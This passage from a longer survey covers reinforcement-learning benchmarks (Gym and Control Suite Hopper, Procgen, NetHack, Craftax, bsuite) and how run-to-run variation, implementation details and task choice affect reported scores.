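The end condition also helps the agent learn. A random policy topples the robot quickly, and the next episode starts with the robot back on its foot. The agent therefore spends nearly all of its training time upright, in states from which it could learn to hop.

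The learning program does have to treat a fall differently from running out of time. Most algorithms train an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much future reward a state is worth, using the target

$$r+\gamma V(s')\ \text{ if the episode could have gone on},\qquad r\ \text{ if the robot fell}$$

where *s*′ is the next state and γ the discount. For a hopper standing upright at step 1,000, the correct target is about 100. If the program mistakes the time limit for a fall, the target is 1, and the agent learns that standing upright is sometimes nearly worthless, for no reason it can see in its observations. Gym's original interface had one signal for both events. Gymnasium has two.

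### The other Hopper

DeepMind released its own set of MuJoCo tasks, the Control Suite, in January 2018. Tassa and colleagues wanted the scores to be easy to interpret. In the benchmark set, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000 and researchers can average them across tasks without rescaling. The suite had an equivalent of every Gym robot except Ant.

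Its Hopper has an extra joint in the torso, so the agent controls four motors and sees 15 numbers. It starts in a random configuration, and a fall does not end the episode. Tassa and colleagues describe the reward for the hop task in words, as a reward for torso height and forward speed. The suite's code multiplies the two:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min\left(1,\ \max(0,\ v/2)\right) & \text{if the torso is at least 0.6 above the foot}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

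Here *v* is the forward speed. The constants 0.6 for height and 2 for speed also appear in ManiSkill's documentation page *mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.hopper*, which describes a copy of this task for a different simulator. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) uses nearly the same product for its own Hopper, with a height of 0.7.

Because the terms multiply, a robot that stands perfectly still earns nothing. The table applies both formulas to a few idealised behaviours.

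| Behaviour | Gym return | Control Suite return |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Falls after 50 steps without getting anywhere | about 50 | 0 |
| Moves at a steady 1 m/s | about 2,000 | about 500 |
| Moves at a steady 2 m/s | about 3,000 | about 1,000 |
| Moves at a steady 3 m/s | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |

In Gym, an agent is rewarded first for staying up a little longer and then for each increase in speed. In the Control Suite, it gets no reward until it is both upright and moving forward, so if it starts on the floor it first has to get up. The Control Suite also stops rewarding extra speed at 2 metres per second, while Gym has no such limit, so an algorithm that is good at going faster than that gains a large advantage only in Gym.

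*A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) used a third version of Hopper, from another software library, rllab. In that version the agent sees 20 numbers, and the penalty on torques has a weight of 0.005 instead of 0.001.

Tassa and colleagues took more care than most to check that their tasks worked. Learning agents are good at finding errors in simulated physics, and it is easy to write a task that is impossible or that an agent can solve by cheating. People can check an Atari game by playing it, but nobody can steer a simulated humanoid by hand. So they ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised each one until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved it properly. They put tasks that no agent solved in a separate set, outside the benchmark. This was sensible quality control, but it limited the benchmark to problems that the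 algorithms of 2015 and 2016 could already solve.

### How simple a policy can be

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues asked whether the Gym tasks needed neural networks. They trained linear policies, which compute each torque as a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. A linear policy for Hopper has 36 parameters, compared with about 5,100 for a typical policy network of the time, which had two hidden layers of 64 units.

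A year later Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, removed most of the learning algorithm as well. (Recht also worked on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.) Their method keeps a matrix *M* of weights that turns observations into actions. It picks random changes δ to the matrix, runs the robot with each change added and again with it subtracted, and moves the matrix towards the changes that scored better:

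$$M \leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left[R(M+\nu\delta_k)-R(M-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

*R* is the return of one episode, ν the size of the trial changes, *b* the number of changes used, α the step size and σ the standard deviation of the returns, which keeps the steps from growing as the returns grow. The method does not use individual actions or rewards within an episode. The table gives the highest average returns reported for the two linear methods and for a neural network trained with TRPO.

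| Task | Linear, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Linear, Mania and colleagues | Neural network, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,909 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,722 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 11,389 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,146 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 11,600 | 6,482 |

Reporting the best of many runs favors the method with the most runs, and Mania's group ran theirs far more often than anyone could run a neural network. Still, even on Humanoid the network had no clear advantage. When a table of weights does as well as a network on a test, researchers can't gain anything on that test by designing a better network. A later section discusses this problem.

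Mania and colleagues' search also kept finding policies that stood still for a thousand steps. During training, they therefore subtracted the bonus for staying upright (1 point per step for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 5 for Humanoid), but they still reported scores under the official rule. The fix was reasonable, but it relied on knowledge of these four tasks and would not help on a task without such a bonus.

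Rajeswaran's group also criticized the tasks for starting every episode in nearly the same position. A policy can then do well by learning one good path, but it fails when something pushes the robot off that path. Policies trained from a wide range of starting positions could recover from large shoves. The Control Suite, released the following year, never starts a task from a single fixed state, for much the same reason.

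### Scores that depend on the run and the code

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested four widely used algorithms (TRPO, PPO, ACKTR and DDPG) on the Gym tasks under one protocol. The first three adjust the policy in small, controlled steps. DDPG learns to estimate the value of each action and trains the policy to pick actions with high estimates.

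| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 | 1,632 |
| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,546 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 2,715 |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 2,965 |

The algorithms rank in exactly the opposite order on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Some adjacent algorithms score too close together to separate, but the gap between DDPG and TRPO is well outside the noise on both tasks. Both tasks involve a simulated robot running forward in a plane, and they share a suite and a physics engine. Henderson's group connected the reversal to stability, because HalfCheetah is hard to knock over, while Hopper falls easily and then loses the rest of the episode.

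A HalfCheetah episode also continues after a fall, so an agent can learn to run on its back, as Irpan shows. He guesses that early in training the agent earned more reward by falling forward than by standing still, then slightly more by pushing harder and doing a backflip. Once it reliably landed on its back, he suggests, learning to move in that position was easier than learning to get up.

Henderson's group then ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two sets of five, a common number to report at the time. The average learning curves of the two sets differed by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also found that public implementations of the same algorithm, run with the same settings, performed very differently, and that multiplying all rewards by a constant could change the outcome.

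Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found out how much such details could explain. They studied PPO, which had largely replaced TRPO. Both algorithms compare the new policy with the old one through the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

and both raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. To stop the policy from changing too much at once, TRPO puts a hard limit on the average distance between the old and new policies. PPO uses a simpler device: the policy gains nothing from pushing ρ outside a narrow band around 1. The standard explanation for PPO's better scores was this clipping.

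OpenAI's code for PPO also contained nine smaller features outside the central idea. They included dividing rewards by a running measure of how much returns vary, lowering the learning rate during training, starting the network from a special kind of random weights, and limiting how fast the value estimate may change. Engstrom's group removed these features from PPO and added them to TRPO.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
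|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, as in OpenAI's code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, central idea only | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

On Hopper, PPO leads TRPO by 470 points, and giving TRPO PPO's extra features closes 423 points of that gap. On Walker2d the features close about half of the gap, and on Humanoid TRPO with the features beats PPO. Without them, PPO is about level with TRPO on Walker2d and slightly ahead on the other two tasks. So most of the improvement people credited to a new algorithm came from features its designers had presented as details or had not mentioned.

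The Humanoid task gives 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, so a return of 1,030 in that column means it fell after at most about 200 of its 1,000 steps. All four versions failed at the task, and their scores mainly measure how long they took to fall over.

### Four algorithms, two Hoppers

None of these experiments tested whether a result from Gym held up in the Control Suite, but Voelcker and colleagues did so for Hopper in 2024. They ran four algorithms that had originally been tested on Gym, using the published settings and 30 seeds each. SAC is a standard model-free algorithm that rewards the agent for varied actions as well as for its score. MBPO trains SAC partly on experience generated by a model of the environment, which it learns during training. ALM learns a model that predicts a compressed summary of the observation. DIAYN learns without any reward from the task.

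One study tested SAC and two model-based methods, MBPO and ALM, on the Gym Hopper, the Control Suite Hopper, and a modified Gym Hopper that did not end the episode after a fall. On the standard Gym version, SAC solved the task, and MBPO and ALM did as well or better. On the Control Suite version, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward even after moderate tuning. Someone who chose a model-based method based on the Gym results would get worse results than with SAC on the Control Suite version.

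The modified Gym task removed early termination to test whether it caused the gap. SAC and ALM scored about as well without termination as with it, and only MBPO got worse, so early termination does not explain most of the gap. The remaining differences include the body, the starting position and the reward rule, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

The result for DIAYN has a clearer cause. DIAYN gives the agent a random label *z* at the start of each episode and trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

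$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where *q* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and *p* the probability of drawing it. The agent therefore tries to behave recognisably differently for each label, and its inventors showed a Gym Hopper that had learned a range of distinct movements in this way. In the Control Suite, Voelcker and colleagues got 20 "skills" of which nearly all those shown were frozen poses. The robot moved into position within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there.

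An agent can earn the maximum reward in DIAYN by taking a pose that immediately identifies its label. With 20 labels, that reward is log 20, about 3 points, at every step. In Gym, most contorted poses count as a fall and end the episode, so the robot had to keep its balance and the skills involved movement. The movement therefore depended on the task's rule for ending episodes, although it looked like an achievement of the algorithm.

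Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge that the two robots have different observations and motors, so perhaps nobody should expect the same results, but they argue that such differences shouldn't matter this much if both tasks stand for the same problem. They tested only algorithms built for Gym, because code has to handle early termination explicitly and adapting other algorithms would have taken a lot of work. TD-MPC2, a model-based method outside the study, does well on the Control Suite Hopper, so the failure does not extend to all model-based methods. The study also covers only one type of robot. Still, it shows evaluation overfitting as Whiteson and colleagues defined it, since methods that did well on the test did badly on a close relative of it. On ImageNet, by comparison, models ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt test set.

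### Versions of the same task

Gym's version numbers were supposed to keep scores comparable, and the Farama Foundation lists the changes to Hopper. Version 1 raised the episode limit to 1,000 steps, so scores from version 0 are not comparable with later ones. Versions 2 and 4 changed the software that connects Gym to MuJoCo. Version 5 fixed a bug that gave the robot its bonus for being upright even on steps when it wasn't. Under the default rules, a fall ends the episode on that same step, so the bug added at most one point to Hopper's score per episode.

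Ant changed more. Its observation had 111 numbers in version 3, 27 in version 4, after the maintainers removed the contact forces by default, and 105 in version 5, after they restored most of them. A score listed only as "Ant" could come from any of these versions.

Since version 3, users can also change the task without changing its name. Hopper-v5 accepts twelve arguments, including the weight of each reward term, the height that counts as a fall and whether a fall ends the episode. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes tools for customising environments easily and for making research reproducible, but a version number guarantees a particular task only if the researcher keeps the default settings.

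### Why people kept using them

Researchers use these tasks mainly because they are familiar and take little compute. According to Irpan, an agent needs between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn one. It gets the joint angles directly, so it doesn't have to learn to see first. This makes it practical to repeat runs many times, which the studies that exposed the tasks' weaknesses relied on. Mania's group ran their method with hundreds of seeds, and Voelcker's used 30 for each algorithm.

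These tasks are also useful for finding bugs. An RL program with a bug usually still runs but learns badly, so it helps to have a task where everyone knows what a working program should score. Irpan once spent six weeks reproducing a published algorithm, which he had expected to take two or three, because his program had several bugs. He was working on Gym's Pendulum, a far easier task than Hopper. One run isn't enough even on a task like this, since three of his ten Pendulum runs still failed after he fixed the bugs, though only the random seed differed between them.

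Used this way, the tasks can show that a method is broken, but they are weak evidence that it is better than another one. Researchers still use them for comparisons. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way of combining an exploring policy with a reward-seeking one, and tested it on the usual five robots, in version 4, with five runs each, and on four tasks with simulated robot arms. The most striking gain was on Ant, where adding the method to an existing algorithm raised the average return from −24 to 1,425. Ant, like Hopper, gives 1 point per step for staying up, so a four-legged robot that does nothing gets about 1,000. The original algorithm did much worse than a motionless robot, and the improved one did only about 400 points better than a motionless robot.

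MuJoCo has developed faster than the five tasks. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) use it to simulate nine humanoid robots, most modelled on real machines, along with four-legged robots and human skeletons with muscles. Their software runs up to 730,000 simulation steps per second on a single consumer graphics card, and a policy they trained in it has controlled a real humanoid through a 43-second sequence of movements. They describe existing benchmarks as fragmented and list "toy locomotion tasks" among the fragments.

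## Attempts at a larger and more varied benchmark, 2016 to 2026

In December 2016, eight months after Gym, OpenAI released *Universe* (2016), a far larger collection of a thousand environments, including Atari games, browser games and simple web pages. OpenAI named ImageNet as its inspiration. Jack Clark of OpenAI hoped that Universe would speed up RL as shared datasets had sped up other parts of AI. In his newsletter, *Import AI* (2016), he suggested that competition in AI was moving from static datasets to environments and computation.

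### Universe and Gym Retro

In Universe, an agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back key presses and mouse movements, as a person would, so in principle any program could become an environment without changes to its code. RL agents normally learn each new task from scratch, and OpenAI wanted a single agent to apply its experience from hundreds of tasks to unfamiliar ones.

An RL task also needs a reward, which was much harder to supply for every program. An Atari emulator can read the score from a known place in memory, but each browser game stores it differently. OpenAI built an image-recognition network to read the score off the screen, and at launch 100 of its 1,000 Flash games had reward rules. Unlike the Atari emulator, the programs ran in real time, so an agent could gather experience quickly only by playing many copies at once. Each copy ran in its own software container,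 and frames and key presses arrived with a variable delay.

OpenAI used Pong, one of the easiest Atari games, to check that an agent could learn at all under these conditions. After an hour of training, its agent scored +17 out of 21. People playing the same version, which ran at four times normal speed, scored −11.

When OpenAI launched Universe, it promised a benchmark for transfer "in upcoming weeks". The suite did not yet have agreed rules of use or a score for ranking methods, so teams working on it had no common result to compare. OpenAI later retired the software and pointed users to a successor.

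That successor, OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), went back to emulators. It covered more than 1,000 games for consoles such as the Sega Genesis and the Game Boy. It also came with a tool for adding games, which let a user with a copy of a game find the score in memory, save starting points and define a task. OpenAI wanted to study whether agents can generalise between games with similar concepts but different appearances.

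PPO did very well on games like Gradius, where each enemy shot down earns points and survival depends on quick reactions. Many of the thousand games had rare rewards or required planning more than a few seconds ahead, and existing algorithms did badly on them. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, agents got stuck in loops that kept adding points, and they never finished the game.

The first contest on the platform set the easier problem of training on some levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and playing others. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents still struggled to generalise from the few training levels available and that progress was hard to measure. If agents can't generalise between levels of Sonic, they will mostly fail a test of transfer between whole games, and a benchmark on which every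 method fails can't rank methods.

### Procgen

Cobbe's co-authors included Christopher Hesse and John Schulman, who had both worked on Gym Retro. To address the shortage of levels, the team wrote new games in which a program generates them.

Procgen is a suite of 16 Atari-style games in which a program generates each level, including its map, its graphics, and the location and timing of enemies. The program can generate a practically endless supply of levels, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on levels it has never seen. This gave RL a counterpart to ImageNet's separate training and test images, although the agent still generates its own experience within each level.

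All 16 games use the same 15 actions and the same small colour picture, so one network fits all of them. To average across games, Cobbe's group rescaled each return *R*:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

The two constants roughly bound the possible returns in each game. Nearly every score then falls between 0 and 1, so no single game can dominate the average the way Beam Rider can on Atari.

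The group then tested how many training levels an agent needs before it can play new levels well. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps each on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on unseen levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their training and test scores.

In many games, the training score itself rose once the set of training levels was large enough. In supervised learning, it often falls as the training set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some training levels helps it on others.

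A second experiment imitated Atari. The agent always began at the same first level, moved on to the next when it finished, and went back to the start when it failed. It rarely got past the 20th level in any game. Agents became competent on the first several levels, but their scores collapsed when the researchers shuffled the order, because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This matters for the Atari results too, because Machado's sticky actions had shown only that DQN responds to the screen, which an agent can do even if it has learned to play just a few screens.

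Procgen's recommended test uses 500 training levels, near the point where generalisation begins, so that differences between methods stay visible. An easier setting uses 200 levels and about an eighth of the compute. The NeurIPS conference hosted a Procgen competition in 2020, which *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks. By 2022, Procgen had become a standard test of generalisation, and researchers ran it alongside Atari. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, calls training on the first 200 levels "common practice" and also reports tests on 26 Atari games.

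Of the suites here, Procgen is arranged most like ImageNet, but it poses a narrower problem than its variety suggests. Its test levels are new, but they come from the same 16 games on which everyone tunes, and a new agent is trained from scratch on each game. Cobbe's group also designed the games so that ordinary agents could make progress with little memory and no special exploration methods. That was sensible for isolating generalisation, but it left out much of what makes Montezuma's Revenge hard.

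Meta-World, from the same year, tests transfer between 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. In the hardest setting, the agent practises 45 of them and then has to learn the other five quickly. Cobbe and colleagues note that the tasks share the same physics, so practice on some could plausibly help with others. Sonic and Gradius have much less in common. Meta-World is also in regular use. For example, TD-MPC2, the method that does well on the Control Suite Hopper, was tested on both suites.

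### NetHack

The next suite used a single, very large game, NetHack, which was first released in 1987 and draws its dungeon in text characters. The player has to go down through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, bring it back up and offer it to a god, which players call ascending. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is final. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) gave the game a Gym interface with 93 actions. They argued that earlier environments with generated levels were either slow or too simple, while theirs ran at speeds competitive with Atari.

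Much of the difficulty comes from how objects interact. To reach Medusa, a player has to cross water, which rusts armour and wipes the writing off scrolls. Grease prevents the rust, makes a bag waterproof and stops a kraken from grabbing the player. But a cursed can of grease coats the player's hands, and the weapon slips out. There are more than 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster. Experts usually take tens of thousands of turns to win, and other players often take far more.

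Küttler's group said they would consider the NetHack Learning Environment solved when an agent won ten games in a row on unseen dungeons, with a randomly chosen character each time. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and recommended that methods meanwhile be compared by in-game score, averaged over 1,000 unseen games. They knew the score was a rough substitute, since expert players can win with very low scores.

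Rewarding NetHack agents for their in-game score turned out to pull them away from finishing the game. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* observes that monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay near the top of the dungeon and collect points without limit. An agent that maximised its score perfectly would never finish the game. The essay proposes rewarding each newly seen map square instead, because each level runs out of new squares and the agent has to go deeper to find more.

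In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, won NetHack under ordinary rules of play, but it had not learned the game by trial and error. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the model won on its third attempt, in 37,140 turns. It had written its own software for reading the screen and sending commands, and it could consult the game's source code. It played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters for beginners.

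Two months later, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) described a search program from the authors' software-testing company, Antithesis, that finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of dungeons. The program searches for a path through a given dungeon, whereas an agent under Küttler's rules gets one attempt at a dungeon it has not seen and may not go back to a saved game.

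Researchers now have a NetHack win that drew on pretrained knowledge and thousands of possible wins by search, but the problem that Küttler and colleagues set, learning to win reliably with any character, is still open. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that reuses NetHack to test language models, notes that agents that learn from scratch particularly struggle with the game.

### Crafter and Craftax

Crafter, which Danijar Hafner released in 2021, is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers wood, builds tools, eats, sleeps and fights. It earns a reward the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, so a single score covers many skills in one world.

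Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) thought that existing environments were either too slow, such as Crafter and NetHack, or too simple, such as Procgen. They rewrote Crafter to run up to 250 times faster on a graphics chip and called the result Craftax-Classic. PPO could now train for a billion steps in under an hour, and it reached about 90% of the maximum reward. This made the game too easy, so they built the much larger Craftax on top of it, with dungeon levels, spells and 67 achievements. Existing methods, including ones designed for exploration, made little progress on Craftax.

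Scores on Craftax-Classic, the fast version, depend strongly on the amount of training. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained a PPO agent on it and recorded how often the agent unlocked each achievement, as a percentage.

| Achievement | 10 million steps | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a stone pickaxe | 20.9 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
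| Collect a diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Eat a plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

Anyone who stopped at 100 million steps would conclude that PPO can't find diamonds.

In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) then took PPO much further on the full game. Her agent achieved a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. It crafted armour, cast fireballs and fought its way down to dungeon level 6, two levels above the final boss. The network has 14 million parameters, about 2,700 times as many as the policy networks researchers typically used for Hopper. It includes an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries memory from one step to the next, so the agent can use things it saw much earlier. It trained for 20 billion steps from random weights, without human games to copy.

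She also measured how hard the game is for an untrained agent by running a randomly initialised network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each and counting which achievements it reached. It entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of the episodes, and 53 of the 67 achievements looked impossible to reach without learning. PPO can still make progress because the achievements build on one another. It makes the lucky early actions more common, and a policy that reliably gathers wood is much more likely to reach an achievement that needs wood by chance. The later steps are harder to learn. Making armour takes time and exposes the agent to monsters, and the benefit comes much later in an episode that can last 100,000 steps.

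PPO dates from 2017 and the LSTM from 1997, so the result suggests that the field didn't need new algorithms for this kind of problem, only bigger networks and far more practice. Some other evidence points the same way. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues traced some of PPO's plateaus to poor estimates of its training loss rather than to weak exploration or a network that was too small. With more copies of the environment running in parallel, their agent kept improving long past five billion steps, where an earlier agent had stalled. Researchers could easily have mistaken such a plateau for proof that PPO cannot explore.

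I would not go as far as calling Craftax nearly solved, though.

The missing 29% includes the deepest levels, where each achievement depends on a long chain of earlier ones. Training for 20 billion steps is also 2,000 times the most Irpan thought a MuJoCo task needed, so the result leaves open whether another method could learn the same things from far less experience.

Some researchers care mainly about that question and use the same game to study it. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* limits training on Craftax-Classic to one million steps. Within that limit, it reports 69.66% of the maximum reward for a method that learns a model of the game, compared with 65.0% for human players and 53.2% for DreamerV3, an earlier method of the same type. Unlike ImageNet, Craftax doesn't fix the amount of training data, so its users have in effect split it into several benchmarks.

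### Why the older suites stayed

Atari and the MuJoCo robots remained in use throughout this period, partly because switching takes work. A program that learns Hopper works with a short list of numbers. For NetHack, Küttler's group had to build a network that learns a representation for each of 5,991 map symbols. The network processes the whole map and a close-up around the hero separately, adds the hero's statistics and feeds everything into a recurrent layer.

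Even then, the interface hid much of the game. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* found that many agents could not see the game's menus. An agent could open one by accident and keep pressing movement keys inside it. Some of what looked like poor learning on NetHack was probably caused by this missing information.

Compute was another obstacle. Training on one Procgen game takes about 24 hours on a GPU, so a single run on all 16 games takes about 384 hours, before any repeats or tuning. The easy setting cuts the total to 48 hours.

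Older benchmarks also have published scores to compare against. A researcher with a new algorithm for Hopper knows what PPO and SAC usually score there. On a new suite, the researcher has to run the rival methods too, and they may not work without retuning, so a careless team might publish misleadingly low scores for them. When Cobbe's group tried Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, on Procgen with its usual settings, it learned almost nothing. The group had to spread training over eight parallel workers to stabilize it, and it still did badly in some games.

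*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 2,000 papers, criticizes researchers for often choosing environments for their popularity rather than their suitability. The criticism is fair, but a popular suite is often the sensible choice for a single team because readers can compare the team's results with those of others.

These costs would probably have fallen if researchers had agreed on a goal, but each new RL suite defined success differently. ImageNet was also expensive by the standards of 2010, and teams paid because they shared the goal of building programs that could label photographs.

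| Suite | What is new when the agent takes the test |
|---|---|
| Universe | Not settled at launch; the aim was any program a person can use |
| Gym Retro | Another game, or another level of the same game |
| Procgen | Another level of the same game |
| Meta-World | Another job for the same robot arm |
| NetHack | Another dungeon and another character |
| Craftax | Another world with the same achievements |

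An agent that generalises well across Procgen levels may explore poorly, and one that explores well may need billions of training steps. Researchers who disagree about which of these qualities matters have no reason to accept each other's benchmark.

Vision researchers also had different goals. Some wanted to find objects in a scene, and others wanted to outline them. ImageNet was still useful to them because a network trained on its photographs was a good starting point for those other tasks. An agent trained on a Procgen game gives a robotics researcher nothing to start from. This difference may explain why reinforcement learning has no ImageNet better than disagreement over goals does, since researchers can unite around a benchmark that doesn't quite match their goals if the best model trained on it is useful to them.

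### Many small tests instead

Some researchers think the search for one large benchmark is a mistake. Their best-known alternative is bsuite, a set of simple environments that Ian Osband and others at DeepMind released in 2019. Each environment tests one ability or a few, such as exploration, memory or generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues quote bsuite's aim of being "an MNIST for reinforcement learning". MNIST is a small dataset of handwritten digits that vision researchers use for quick checks.

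Its exploration test is a square grid with *N* rows. The agent starts in the top left corner and at each step drops one row and moves left or right. Moving right costs a little, and the only large reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right every time. An agent that picks at random manages this with probability

$$2^{-N}$$

which for 20 rows is about one in a million. The evaluator makes the grid larger until the method fails, and the size at which it fails is a direct measure of how well the method explores. Running this takes little compute. A score of 71% on Craftax, by contrast, mixes exploration with memory, planning and the sheer number of training steps.

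*MiniHack the Planet* (2021) similarly argues that the full game of NetHack makes it hard to study one research question at a time. MiniHack therefore lets researchers build small custom tasks out of NetHack's monsters and objects.

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* used it in this way. One task tested whether agents could use a menu once they could see it, by rewarding them for picking up the right one of two gems in a pile. Another tested whether agents could read their own inventory, by giving the hero a ring that protected against either fire or cold and a choice of which enemies to fight. Agents with the improved interface learned both tasks. But when PPO was trained on the full game with all the changes combined, the gain was modest. The small rooms had shown that each change worked, but they could not show how much the changes would help in the full game.

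## What a reliable comparison costs, and how often the choice of tasks changes the winner, 2018 to 2026

Modest gains, like PPO's on the full game of NetHack, are hard to tell from luck, because the same RL program gets a different score with a different random seed, as Henderson's group found with TRPO. To show that one method beats another, researchers therefore have to run both several times on several tasks and combine the scores. The number of runs largely determines how much computing the comparison takes, and the choice of tasks can change which method wins.

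### Why identical programs score differently

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues compare repeated runs of an algorithm to rats of one breed learning the same maze. Each agent starts with different random weights and then has different experiences, and these differences compound. An agent that happens to turn left early on learns from data about the left side of the maze and may then go left more often.

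To measure the effect, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran each algorithm 100 times on each task. They took the gap between a very good run and a very bad one, as a share of the range of scores on that task:

$$\text{spread}=\frac{\text{95th percentile}-\text{5th percentile}}{\text{maximum}-\text{minimum}}$$

The spread never exceeded 5% for small image classifiers. On 21 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for its predecessor, TD-MPC. On five Atari games, it was 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow.

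The scores often don't follow a bell curve either. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC on robot tasks, and a standard statistical test rejected a bell curve for about two thirds of the combinations of algorithm and task. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO's 100 runs scored near zero and the rest did far better, so hardly any scored close to the average.

Rare failures are easy to miss altogether. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on Puddle World, one of the small tasks that Whiteson's group had used, about 5% of the runs went very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these failures is

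$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

Six in ten researchers would see ten good runs and report an average that is too high, with an error bar that is too narrow. In this case, it took about 20 runs to get an accurate error bar and about 30 to estimate the average well.

Error bars also cause confusion. The standard error of an average is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of runs. It shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the spread of the runs does not. Even when a narrow standard-error band around a learning curve shows that the researchers know the average well, the next run could still fail.

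### Turning many scores into one

Researchers put the scores from different games on a common scale, such as the human-normalised one, and then need a rule for combining them. Here are invented scores for two methods on four games, with two runs per game.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.0, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Game 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Game 3 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.4 |
| Game 4 | 6.0, 12.0 | 2.0, 3.0 |
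| Mean | 2.64 | 1.20 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.225 |

Method B does better on three of the four games, but method A has the higher mean because of its huge scores on Game 4. The interquartile mean (IQM) limits that effect. To compute it for A, sort the eight scores, discard the lowest two and the highest two, and average the rest:

$$\text{IQM}_A=\frac{0.4+0.6+0.9+1.1}{4}=0.75$$

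The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, here 1. Scores above the target earn no extra credit, as with the capped mean used for Agent57.

The IQM suits a collection of games in which some are trivial and others nearly impossible, but within a single task it can hide important failures. Patterson and colleagues saw some DQN agents in Lunar Lander fly off into space, and a few in Cliff World learn to jump off the cliff in every episode. An IQM over those runs would leave these failures out. A measure that includes the worst runs is better for a researcher who needs a method that works every time.

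Whichever rule researchers choose, they can use a method called the bootstrap to compute an interval for the result. Given 100 scores, a program draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and computes the average. It does this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The method requires few assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it can only redraw scores the runs produced, so if no run failed, no redrawn sample will contain a failure.

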